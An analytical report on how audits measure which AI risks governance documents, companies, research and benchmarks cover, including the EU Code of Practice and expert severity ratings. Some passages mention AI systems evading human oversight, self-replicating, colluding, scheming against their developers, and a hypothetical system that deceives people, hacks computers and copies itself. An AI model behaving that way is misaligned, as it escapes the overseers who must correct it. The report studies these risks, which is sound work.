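The first and last rows describe the same 21 guidelines. The first heading is so broad that a guideline can qualify without mentioning nature. Hagendorff adds that guidelines repeatedly describe AI as helping to create a sustainable society while ignoring the lithium mining, rare minerals, electricity and discarded hardware involved in making and running AI systems. The only guideline with a passage on hidden costs is a 2018 report by the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. The hidden-costs heading also covers low-paid data labelling and content moderation, so at most one guideline covers environmental harm from AI.

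The middle figure is only a rough measure of attention to the environment. In some of the 14 guidelines, sustainability means peace, fairer societies or insights that stay valid over time, and Jobin and colleagues filed some references to the planet under beneficence instead. They still judged the gap especially serious, because AI needs enormous computing power and therefore a lot of energy.

The evidence supports only a narrow claim, that AI documents often mention sustainability as something AI could promote but seldom deal with the environmental damage AI itself causes. Two reviews from 2019 and the counts of US federal documents from 2026 all support this, even though they used different lists and were years apart.

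The reviews, like the AGORA counts, leave out general environmental law, so they can't show that AI's environmental harms are ungoverned. A new list of risks doesn't fix this, because the omission happens when the auditors choose which documents to include.

The choice of which documents to include can change how well covered a risk appears. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* includes the GDPR, a general data-protection law that applies to far more than AI, and this adds to its coverage of privacy. It includes no general environmental law. Franklin acknowledges that the outcome for every risk depends partly on whether policies not written for AI can adapt to it, but the matrix doesn't score those policies. Finding out whether AI's energy and water use are badly governed would require a review of energy, water and planning law.

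### Which gaps could the other lists have found?

The next table shows whether the four audits with published counts had a category for each recurring risk, and what they found.

| Risk | *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* | Jobin and colleagues | Hagendorff | *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms to workers | Labour displacement, in a low-scoring area | Partly, under solidarity (6 of 84) | Future of employment (8 of 21) | No company policy, one government policy |
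| Environmental harm | No domain of its own | Sustainability (14 of 84) | Hidden costs (1 of 21) | No heading |
| Power centralisation | Part of a domain that scores 0.85 | No principle | No category | Partly, under unfair market practices |
| Information pollution | Domain scores 0.62 | No principle | No category, but related abuses rarely discussed | Only deception, manipulation and similar acts |
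| Competitive dynamics | No domain of its own | No principle | Shares a category with military use | No heading |
| AI welfare | No domain of its own | No principle | No category, but machine consciousness absent from all 21 | No heading |
| Multi-agent risks | No domain of its own | No principle | No category | No heading |

Of these gaps, the one around work has the best support from other audits, though their results vary. In Hagendorff's review, eight of 21 guidelines cover employment, which puts it in the middle of his list, well ahead of hidden costs. The other lists cover lost jobs, workers' rights and surveillance, which are closer to MIT's subdomain on inequality and job quality than to its subdomain on the devaluation of human effort. There is therefore decent support for the view that AI documents neglect workers, but almost none outside the MIT audits for the more specific claim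 that they neglect human skill losing its value.

The only outside support for the AI welfare gap is Hagendorff's remark about machine consciousness, which is based on 21 guidelines from 2019 or earlier. The multi-agent gap has no outside support. Franklin reports that even single autonomous agents, which can book flights or manage money unsupervised, don't fit neatly into any of the 29 subcategories. Problems between several such agents would fit even less well.

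*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) has a list better suited to this purpose, with 13 categories of large-scale risk derived from 86 academic papers. Environment, information and power each have a category, and the category for harms to non-humans includes the creation of AI that can suffer. Scoring laws against this list would test several of the MIT results, though it has no separate category for interacting AI systems. The test wouldn't be fully independent, because Peter Slattery, the lead author of the MIT repository, also helped write the taxonomy.

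## Are the same risks missing from companies' policies, research and safety tests?

Some are, but the gaps vary by source. Few companies assess AI's effect on the environment or have policies to protect workers from AI, and laws and guidelines also rarely cover these risks. AI developers pay less attention to discrimination, and more to loss of control, than the coverage in US federal documents would suggest. Those documents rarely mention AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, but the EU's Code of Practice lists loss of control among the four risks that makers of the most advanced models should always assess.

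### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic calculations), according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026). The Code of Practice gives developers one optional way to comply with these rules. They may also show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission was due to start enforcing the extra rules on 2 August 2026.

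Developers who follow the Code look for systemic risks in two ways: they always assess the risks named in the Code, and they draw up their own list of others. According to CSET, the named risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For the developer's own list, according to ALLAI (2025), the Code points to risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society, with examples ranging from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compared this two-part approach with the safety frameworks of five companies.

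A developer could put many of the recurring gaps on its own list. It must include biological weapons, but it decides for itself whether its models threaten society by, for instance, concentrating power. AI welfare has no obvious place under any of these headings, which seem to be about harm to people. Information pollution overlaps with manipulation, but a flood of careless AI-written articles would probably not count as manipulation if nobody was trying to mislead anyone.

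Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act defines systemic risk too narrowly. It ties the risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, although weaker models can also discriminate or make false statements on a large scale. They compare AI with banking, where the danger is that one failure spreads to other institutions, and argue that the Act overlooks interactions between AI systems. They think the EU's Digital Services Act handles systemic risk better. Its systemic-risk duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the risks it lists include harm to civic discourse and elections. Some information pollution may therefore fall under platform law, and an audit limited to AI rules would miss it.

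The Code is much stricter about misuse than about inequality. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how the EU's rules apply to autonomous AI agents. It finds that the Code requires extensive measures to prevent misuse and protect cybersecurity, while the Act itself contains fairly little on misuse. It also finds the Act lacking on who benefits from agents and on whether agents' decisions treat people fairly.

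### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison of AI developers. Seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Companies with an F (of 9) |
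|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | 4 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | 2 |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | 2 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | 4 |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | 6 |

Existential safety covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The panel gave this category its lowest grades, yet alignment and control scored highest in Franklin's matrix of governance documents, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored well above average. These results are compatible because Franklin checked whether documents contain provisions on a risk, while the panel judged whether a company's preparations are good enough.

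The panel's judgements are hard to check. The reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they agreed. The evidence also comes largely from what companies choose to disclose, and only five of the nine companies answered the survey.

The Index itself has no indicator specifically about jobs, the environment, AI welfare, interacting AI systems or the concentration of power. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the Index's domain on current harms leaves out real-world effects such as concentrated power, environmental costs and the erosion of people's ability to think independently. It explains that many such harms are hard to measure, to trace to one company or to compare between companies.

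An index of companies needs evidence that distinguishes one company from another, and a harm that builds up from all their products at once doesn't provide it. Such a harm can therefore be left out for reasons other than a lack of concern. The 2026 edition did add an indicator on serious safety incidents and another on military use, and the Future of Life Institute plans to cover more of the harms that are hard to measure.

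According to the Index, Google DeepMind has added manipulation and misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) to its framework. Both are close to risks named in the Code. The Index reports no similar progress by any company on jobs, the environment or concentrated power, but it has no indicators for these subjects, so it could easily have missed such progress.

### Companies in other industries

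Most of the companies that will use AI on their staff and customers don't build advanced models. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) examines the public disclosures of 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. About 44% report having an AI strategy, and 40% report that their board or a committee oversees AI. Only 12% report a policy to ensure that a human supervises AI systems.

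The companies give some attention to workers, but more of them report AI training than policies to protect workers. While 31% say they have AI training programmes, only 12% offer structured training with comprehensive coverage. According to a Thomson Reuters article on the same data, 14% have policies to reduce AI's negative effects on workers.

Environmental harm gets less attention, but the main figure is easy to misread. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO state that 72% of companies report no AI impact assessment of any kind. Beneath that, under the words "Of the companies that do", they give 11% as the share that report environmental impact assessments. If the 11% refers only to the other 28%, then about 3% of all companies (0.28 × 0.11), or roughly 90, report one.

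An earlier batch of the data supports this reading. Digital Journal's *Majority of companies fail to measure AI's energy impact* reports that 97% of the first 1,000 companies had not assessed the environmental or energy impact of their AI systems. By the same calculation, the 7% figure for human rights assessments works out to about 2% of all companies.

These figures cover only what companies publish. A company may assess the electricity use of all its computers without singling out AI, or have an unpublished internal policy. A bank that rents an AI model may be unable to find out how much energy the model uses. Even so, the disclosures are independent evidence of the gaps on work and the environment, because their categories come from UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and have no connection with MIT's.

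### Published research

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* is an audit of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from o3-mini, an OpenAI model, the researchers identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 corporate and 795 academic, and sorted them into eight subjects. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks that appear once people are using AI, such as medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasion and copyright.

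Only 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic ones deal with these high-stakes areas. Corporate safety research increasingly concentrates on alignment and pre-release testing, and the researchers conclude that only universities now study ethics and bias. If so, corporate research differs from US federal documents, where discrimination is one of the risks with the most concrete measures.

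The researchers blame commercial incentives, because a company has little reason to publish evidence that its product misleads or harms customers. This probably explains part of the gap, but universities don't sell these products and their share is only two percentage points higher. The researchers also say that outsiders can't get data on how people use AI systems, an explanation that fits the academic figure better.

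The method may also understate what companies do. The audit excludes system cards, the documents in which developers report test results for a new model, so it doesn't count persuasiveness tests that appear only there. A keyword search will miss papers that describe a risk in other words. Of the risks that the MIT-based audits find neglected, only information pollution resembles any of the search topics, so the audit can't show whether researchers neglect others, such as AI welfare or the concentration of power.

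An older study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024), sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found few or no papers on multi-agent safety (the safety of interacting AI systems), safety by design, or "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give bad tendencies in order to study them. Delaney and Guest expected companies' incentives to work on these three areas to stay weak.

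This gives the multi-agent gap some support from outside the MIT taxonomy, which the audits of laws and guidelines that used other lists of risks did not provide. But the study covers only technical research from three companies, and it ends before AI agents came into wide use.

### Counting test questions

Much of the public testing of AI models relies on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked whether six well-known benchmarks test for the risks in the EU Code. For each of the benchmarks' 194,955 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, identified which of 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies from the Code the question tested, if any. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with those of human experts (a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 1 is perfect agreement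 and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The Code doesn't specify which capabilities and tendencies belong to which of its four named risks, so Prandi and colleagues decided this themselves. The table gives their totals. The last column counts only the questions on the dangerous capability itself.

| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the capability itself |
|---|---|---|---|
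| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research |

The questions behind the 88.2% include 104,640 about false statements ("hallucination") and 56,249 about discriminatory bias, but only 642 (0.3% of the corpus) that test whether a model can persuade, manipulate or deceive. The 88.2% therefore does not mean that developers thoroughly test whether their models can manipulate people. Counting only those 642 questions, manipulation gets about as little attention as loss of control.

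Two large benchmarks supply most of the 194,955 questions. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, supplies 115,700. The study counts any wrong answer to a factual question in MMLU as a hallucination, even if the model simply didn't know the answer. BBQ, a benchmark about social stereotypes, supplies 96.4% of the questions on bias. Neither benchmark was designed to test whether an AI system could change a voter's mind.

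The number of questions is also a poor measure of how much a test can reveal. A multiple-choice question may take a model seconds, while a realistic hacking exercise may take hours and still count as one item. Adding 50 such exercises to the six benchmarks would raise the share for cyber offence from 0.82% to 0.84%, although they might reveal far more than the 31 existing questions.

Prandi and colleagues partly correct for benchmark size by calculating percentages within each benchmark and then averaging them. Bias drops from second place to third, and the tendency to use capabilities harmfully rises from under 1% to about 12%, almost entirely because of one newer benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. Five categories have no questions at all, so they stay at zero under any weighting. Three are the capabilities in the last row of the table, and the other two are collusion between AI systems and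 conflict or poor coordination between them.

The small totals are also less reliable than they look. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 are about misalignment, and most of those ask about ethical theories from philosophy exams. Prandi and colleagues also count the same 813 questions towards manipulation.

The choice of benchmarks matters even more than the counting. Prandi and colleagues first surveyed what five developers report using, and found SecureBio's biosecurity tests in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. The six benchmarks in the final analysis don't include these tests. The researchers also acknowledge that developers commission specialised and often confidential tests from outside organisations. Their evidence supports the claim that popular public benchmarks can't show compliance with the Code, but not the claim that developers never test for weapons, hacking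 or loss of control.

### Newer test collections

Developers and researchers now have public tests for all four of the Code's named risks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that new safety benchmarks have expanded, but progress is uneven and lags behind AI adoption. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted them under the four risks and tested 18 models.

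This collection avoids some of the problems of *Bench-2-CoP*. It caps the number of items from each benchmark so that a very large one can't dominate. The researchers also reword each item and place it in a simulated work setting with documents and earlier messages, since a model may have seen a public question during training. A model's score falls by 14 to 37 points if only its worst response to each item counts, which suggests that testing only one wording can miss unsafe behaviour.

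Manipulation, the best-covered risk in *Bench-2-CoP*, now has the lowest of the four scores for seven of nine developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This doesn't prove that manipulation is the greatest danger, because the tests for one risk may be harder than those for another. Manipulation also seems difficult to test. A human checked a sample of the reworded items and judged that 83% still tested the original harm, with manipulation the least consistent category.

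Some developers also run tests that the six older benchmarks lack. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with solid evaluations of whether its models can do AI research on their own and whether they scheme against their developers, but criticises xAI for publishing no data on AI research capabilities. Testing for loss of control therefore varies between developers, and it is no longer accurate to say that nobody does it.

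The new collection does little to fill the other recurring gaps. Emmerson and colleagues used the MIT AI Risk Repository to connect benchmarks with harms, but grouped the results under the Code's four risks. They say coverage is uneven across these risks and that some harms may be weakly represented or absent. The dashboard has no heading for AI welfare, the concentration of power or the devaluation of human work.

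### Tests of social impact

Standard tests also measure social harms poorly because many of these harms aren't properties of a model. Researchers can ask a model 1,000 questions to measure how often it repeats a stereotype, but they can't find out that way how many translators lost work after its release.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, along with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They checked seven subjects:

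- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance across groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content

Developers' own reports are sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact has declined. The decline on bias fits the finding that companies have largely left ethics and bias research to universities. Outside researchers cover bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously, so bias is missing more from developers' work than from the evidence as a whole.

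Outsiders have more trouble filling gaps in reporting on environmental impact and data labour. They can test a model for stereotypes through its public interface, but only the developer has authoritative information on its infrastructure, its costs and the people who moderate its content. Developers interviewed by Reuel and colleagues described disclosing such information as a low priority unless it helps a product win customers or a rule requires it. More academic research would therefore add little on these two subjects unless developers release the data.

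Reuel and colleagues chose their seven subjects because developers control them and can often assess them before anyone uses the model. They left out the second level of the taxonomy they adapted, which covers effects on people and society, including inequality, job changes and the concentration of authority. That choice was practical because these effects depend on how people use a model, which the developer of a general-purpose model may not know in advance. Companies that adopt the model know more about how they use it, but 72% of the companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO data report no AI impact assessment.

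## How much does the agreement among audits prove?

The agreement proves less than the number of audits suggests. Three of the audits share a taxonomy and several authors, and two of these also share documents and scores. Audits with their own lists of risks confirm that AI rules and guidelines contain little about environmental harm and harm to workers, but they can't confirm most of the other gaps because their lists have no category for those risks.

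### Seven audits side by side

The table compares seven audits of risk frameworks, laws, policies and ethics guidelines. The first three use the MIT taxonomy. "Low" means a risk ranks in the bottom third of that audit's headings, and "no category" means the audit published no result for the risk or for a heading that clearly includes it. Franklin's essay gives averages only for whole domains, so that column shows how the relevant domain scored. The MIT AI Risk Initiative names only the five most-covered and five least-covered risks for AGORA as a whole, so three cells have no published rank.

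| Risk | Risk frameworks (MIT) | AGORA (MIT) | Federal documents (MIT) | Franklin | Jobin and colleagues | Hagendorff | AIR 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI welfare | low | low | low | no category | no category | no category | no category |
| Multi-agent risks | low | low | low | no category | no category | no category | no category |
| Devaluation of human effort | not low | low | low | no category | no category | no category | no category |
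| Power centralisation | not low | low | low | not low | no category | no category | no category |
| Environmental harm | not low | low | low | no category | low | low | no category |
| Harms to workers | not low | not published | low | low | low | not low | low |
| Information pollution | low | not published | not low | not low | no category | no category | no category |
| Competitive dynamics | low | not published | not low | no category | no category | no category | no category |

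The three MIT audits account for 15 of the 20 cells marked "low". The other four audits have 32 cells, but 24 of these are marked "no category", which leaves eight results from outside the MIT taxonomy. Five of those eight are "low", and all five concern work or the environment.

Every audit in the table that has a category for AI welfare and multi-agent risks finds little coverage of them, but all of these audits use the same category.

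Two cells would change if "low" meant the bottom nine of 24 instead of the bottom eight. Information pollution ranks 16th in the federal documents, and the devaluation of human effort ranks 16th in the risk frameworks. Loss of human agency isn't in the table because it ranks above the bottom eight in both MIT audits with published counts.

### What the audits have in common

Audits can share a taxonomy, documents, a coder or authors. The next table shows the main overlaps.

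| Pair of audits | Taxonomy | Documents | Coder | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk frameworks and AGORA | same | different | different | five in common |
| Risk frameworks and federal documents | same | different | different | three in common |
| AGORA and federal documents | same | 684 in common | same | five in common |
| Jobin and colleagues, and Hagendorff | different | 19 in common | different | none in common |
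| Franklin and AIR 2024 | different | at least the EU's AI Act | different | none in common |

The federal study by Hung and colleagues reused the AGORA scores, so anyone who cites both audits as evidence of a gap is largely citing the same scores twice. The count of risk frameworks is more independent, because people coded it and its material is mostly research papers. But it uses the same definitions, so if the definition of a risk is too narrow, all three audits will leave out relevant texts.

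Peter Slattery, Alexander Saeri and Neil Thompson co-wrote all three MIT audits. This makes the results easy to compare. But people who have worked together for years will probably make the same judgment in doubtful cases, such as whether a warning about chatbots replacing illustrators concerns job quality or the value of human effort.

The choice of coder also matters, and members of the same group have tested language models on a related task. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 measures against AI risk from 13 documents. When the team used language models to extract the measures, the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted them. The models were more useful for suggesting a category for each measure, because a person then checked every suggestion.

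Scoring AGORA documents resembles this second task more than the first, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody checks every AGORA score.

Overlap also occurs inside a single audit. The MIT team started from a 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, and its 74 frameworks include that taxonomy and two related papers with the same lead author. These three make up a quarter of the 12 frameworks that include unequal performance across groups. Without them, the share of frameworks that include this risk would fall from 16% to about 13%. AI welfare appears in only two frameworks, so one research team with a few related publications could double its count.

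The overlap is likely to grow. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes an online tool that uses the MIT taxonomy as a "shared backbone" for four collections: published risks, real incidents, governance documents and measures against risk. Three more will be added. Users can pick a subdomain and see how many risks, incidents and laws fall under it.

If all the numbers for a subdomain are small, its definition may be the reason. Michaels and colleagues also warn that comparison is limited because the incident collection puts each incident under one domain, even if it involves several.

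### Why dependent audits count for less

Averaging several audits' estimates of how much attention a risk gets will cancel much of the error if their errors are unrelated, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. But if the errors have a common cause, such as a badly worded category, the estimates will all be off in the same direction and the average will be no better than a single audit.

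The effective number of independent audits puts a figure on this:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of audits and r is the correlation of their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If each audit's error has variance v, the average of n audits has an error variance of v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of fully independent audits has an error variance of v divided by their number. Setting the two variances equal and solving for the number of independent audits gives the formula.

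Take six audits:

- If r is 0.8, they count as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 6 / 5 = 1.2 independent audits.
- If r is 0.3, they count as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 6 / 2.5 = 2.4.

These values of r are illustrations, not estimates. Measuring r would require a reliable standard to compare each audit with, and there isn't one.

More audits of the same kind would add very little. A seventh would raise the effective number from 1.2 to 1.21 if r is 0.8, or from 2.4 to 2.5 if r is 0.3. The effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 in the first case and about 3.3 in the second. An audit whose errors were unrelated to the others' would, if properly weighted, raise it from 1.2 to 2.2 in the first case. So one audit with a new list, new documents and a new coder would add more than any number of further studies of AGORA.

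The formula uses one value of r for every pair of audits, although the AGORA and federal results are much closer to each other than either is to a 2019 review of ethics guidelines. It also assumes that every audit has a result, but only three of the seven have one for AI welfare. With n = 3 and r = 0.8, those three count as 3 / 2.6, or about 1.15. Their agreement therefore adds little to the first one's finding, though that finding may well be right.

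### How a category list can create a gap

Auditors can create a gap by splitting a topic. Suppose that 20 of 100 documents discuss AI's effects on work, and the auditors split this topic into lost jobs, pay, working conditions and skills. If each document discusses only one of these, and they divide evenly, each category will appear in 5% of documents. A topic in the middle of the ranking could become four neglected ones without any change in the documents. If all 20 documents discuss all four, each category will appear in 20%. Splitting therefore lowers the percentages most when few documents discuss more than one of the categories.

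In a real example from the MIT taxonomy, late in its development, Slattery and colleagues split one subdomain into AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, now in 49% of frameworks, and AI systems with dangerous capabilities, in 26%. In their table of frameworks, 17 of the 19 that include dangerous capabilities also include conflicting goals. Merging the two subdomains again would add only two frameworks to the count for conflicting goals, so the split did not create a gap in that subdomain.

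Splitting socioeconomic harms into several categories can't explain their low coverage in the federal documents either. Power centralisation has 21 mentions, inequality and job quality 36, and the devaluation of human effort 16. A merged category would have at most 73 mentions, or 10.7% of the 684 documents, because some documents may mention more than one of these harms. Even with 73, it would rank 15th of the remaining 22 categories and have less than a quarter as many mentions as system security.

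Merging categories can instead hide a gap. An early version of the taxonomy had a separate subcategory for lethal autonomous weapons. The final version puts them with cyberattacks and other weapons, in a subdomain that 60% of frameworks include. An audit that uses the final list can't show whether autonomous weapons themselves are well covered or barely covered.

Some categories were also small from the start. The team added AI welfare after finding what it calls a "minor theme" that fitted nowhere else, so the category was unlikely to be common in the same set of frameworks. This doesn't apply to the federal documents, which the team didn't use to create the category.

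Auditors can also apply a category to documents written before it was defined. The description of multi-agent risks draws on a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, but auditors have applied it to frameworks from as early as 2016 and federal documents from 2020. All five frameworks that include multi-agent risks date from 2024 or 2025. They make up 7% of all the frameworks but 16% of the 31 coded ones from those two years, about the same as information pollution's share of the full set. The 7% figure is therefore low partly because the collection includes older frameworks, but 26 of the 31 recent ones also omit the risk.

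AGORA's omission of general law, by contrast, would make some risks look thinly covered under any set of categories.

### What the shared taxonomy does not explain

The taxonomy alone doesn't decide the results, because two audits that use the same one ranked its risks very differently. The rank correlation between the audit of risk frameworks and the audit of federal documents is only about 0.2, or about 0.3 without governance failure. With 24 categories the figure is imprecise, and by a standard calculation the underlying value could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6.

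The two rankings do agree at the very bottom, where both place AI welfare and multi-agent risks. Among 24 risks there are 276 possible pairs, so two unrelated rankings would have a 1 in 276 chance of sharing the same bottom two, which makes coincidence an unlikely explanation. Either people who write about AI risks and people who write federal policy both neglect these two risks, or something about the categories keeps the counts low wherever anyone applies them.

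Their late addition to the list can't alone explain why both risks have low counts. The taxonomy that the MIT team started from also lacked categories for AI system security, governance failure, unreliable AI systems and competitive dynamics, which are now the four most-mentioned risks in the federal documents. A new category can evidently have a high count if policymakers discuss the subject.

These four also show how much a list can leave out. If the team had applied the original taxonomy unchanged to federal policy, it would have had no categories for the risks federal documents mention most.

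### What all the audits would miss

A risk can't appear at the bottom of an audit's ranking if the audit has no category for it. In 2024, the MIT taxonomy had 23 subdomains and none for multi-agent risks, so an auditor using it could not have reported the gap on those risks, which is now among the clearest in the MIT audits. Franklin's list has a similar problem with autonomous agents.

AI in robots may be a current example. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a framework by Perlo and colleagues on "embodied AI", which acts in the physical world through robots and other machines. The framework has four main groups of risks, one of which is physical risks. None of the MIT taxonomy's 24 subdomains is specifically about injuries from robots, and the coders placed the framework's contents in nine existing subdomains, such as privacy, inequality and governance failure.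 An audit that uses this taxonomy therefore won't show legal coverage of robots as a separate result.

Auditors can estimate how much their list misses by reporting how many items didn't fit. Saeri and colleagues did this for their list of measures against risk, and 16 of 831 measures (about 2%) didn't fit. Slattery and colleagues revised their taxonomy until it covered every relevant risk, so they had no leftovers to count. Counting leftovers is an incomplete measure because it can include only risks that somebody has already written down.

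Language is another common limit. Slattery and colleagues excluded non-English work because they lacked the resources to obtain and translate it, and AGORA is also mostly in English. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* includes Chinese policies but lacks categories for most of the risks in the first table. A Japanese or Brazilian document that discusses AI welfare at length would probably not affect any of the results in that table.

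Hung and colleagues note that AGORA may also lack some national security documents because they are classified. National security is already one of the best-covered sectors in their study, and classified papers seem more likely to concern weapons, hacking and rivalry with other states than the welfare of AI systems. Including them would probably change the top and middle of the ranking more than the bottom. Military planning for many AI systems acting together is a possible exception.

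Finally, the audits count risks one at a time. Twenty-four categories make 276 pairs of risks, and none of the seven audits scores them. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their repository doesn't capture interactions between risks, although they think the worst scenarios involving dangerous capabilities will probably combine several. For example, a system that can deceive people, break into computers and copy itself is more dangerous than three systems that can each do one of these things. A law could get the top score for both hacking and fraud without addressing a system that uses one to commit the other.

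The same problem affects risks that people and AI systems cause together. The coders could not name either humans or AI as the main cause of about 20% of all risks in the repository, often because the source was unclear or described an interaction. The share is 50% for the loss of human agency and 41% for information pollution, the two highest of any subdomain. Such risks may be harder to recognise in a legal text, which usually tells a particular person or company what to do.

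### Where separate audits do agree

The agreement among audits is most convincing for environmental harm. The 2019 reviews of ethics guidelines, the federal counts, the company data from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, and Reuel and colleagues' study of developers' reports all found it neglected. They used different lists, material and coders, and have no authors in common. Their errors are still somewhat related, because all of them looked only for material specifically about AI.

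The finding that harm to workers is neglected has similar support, and *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* extends it to Chinese and EU rules. The gap is mainly in laws and company policies, as lists of AI risks often include harm to workers.

The finding that multi-agent risks are neglected has more outside support than the first table shows, because the table leaves out audits of research and tests. Delaney and Guest found the same gap in company research, and Prandi and colleagues found it in public benchmarks. Neither study used the MIT taxonomy or Claude, but they also can't show what developers test today.

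None of the four lists from outside MIT has a category for AI welfare, which one could add to Hagendorff's remark about machine consciousness. It's reasonable to infer that the lists' authors didn't think of the subject or didn't consider it a risk, but the evidence is weak because three of the same lists also lack a clear category for the concentration of power, which 41% of published frameworks include.

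Among the risks that rank low in AGORA, the evidence of neglect is weakest for power centralisation and the devaluation of human effort. No audit outside the MIT group finds that either gets little coverage, and neither ranks in the bottom third for coverage in published risk frameworks. The evidence that policymakers neglect them comes from the AGORA mapping and the federal study, which both rely on the same language model's scores.

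## Do experts rate the under-covered risks as serious?

Experts consider some of the under-covered risks very serious. Power centralisation appears in only 3.1% of US federal AI documents, but a panel of 272 experts ranked it fourth of 24 risks for expected harm. The panel also gave high ratings to environmental harm, inequality and, on one question, pollution of the information ecosystem. Multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort didn't reach the top five on any of the study's main rankings, and the panel's ratings of AI welfare mean very little.

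### How the experts rated the risks

The ratings come from the Delphi study that Hung and colleagues used as their benchmark for sectors. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 risks themselves, in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. All three rounds were completed by 214 of them.

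Each expert rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible (1), minor (2), substantial (3), severe (4) and catastrophic (5). Multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results gives the expected severity. For example, an expert who assigns 10%, 15%, 25%, 30% and 20% to the five levels gets:

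(1 × 0.10) + (2 × 0.15) + (3 × 0.25) + (4 × 0.30) + (5 × 0.20) = 3.35

Harm in any of ten areas could qualify as catastrophic. Examples include more than a million deaths, financial losses of at least $100 billion, the collapse of democracy worldwide, and a total surveillance state.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their current practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately didn't specify these efforts, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a licensing system.

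The five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual were:

| Risk | Expected severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
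| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The order within the top five means little, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth. The experts gave false information a much lower chance of catastrophe than the others but almost the same expected severity, so they must have given it a higher chance of harm just below the catastrophic level.

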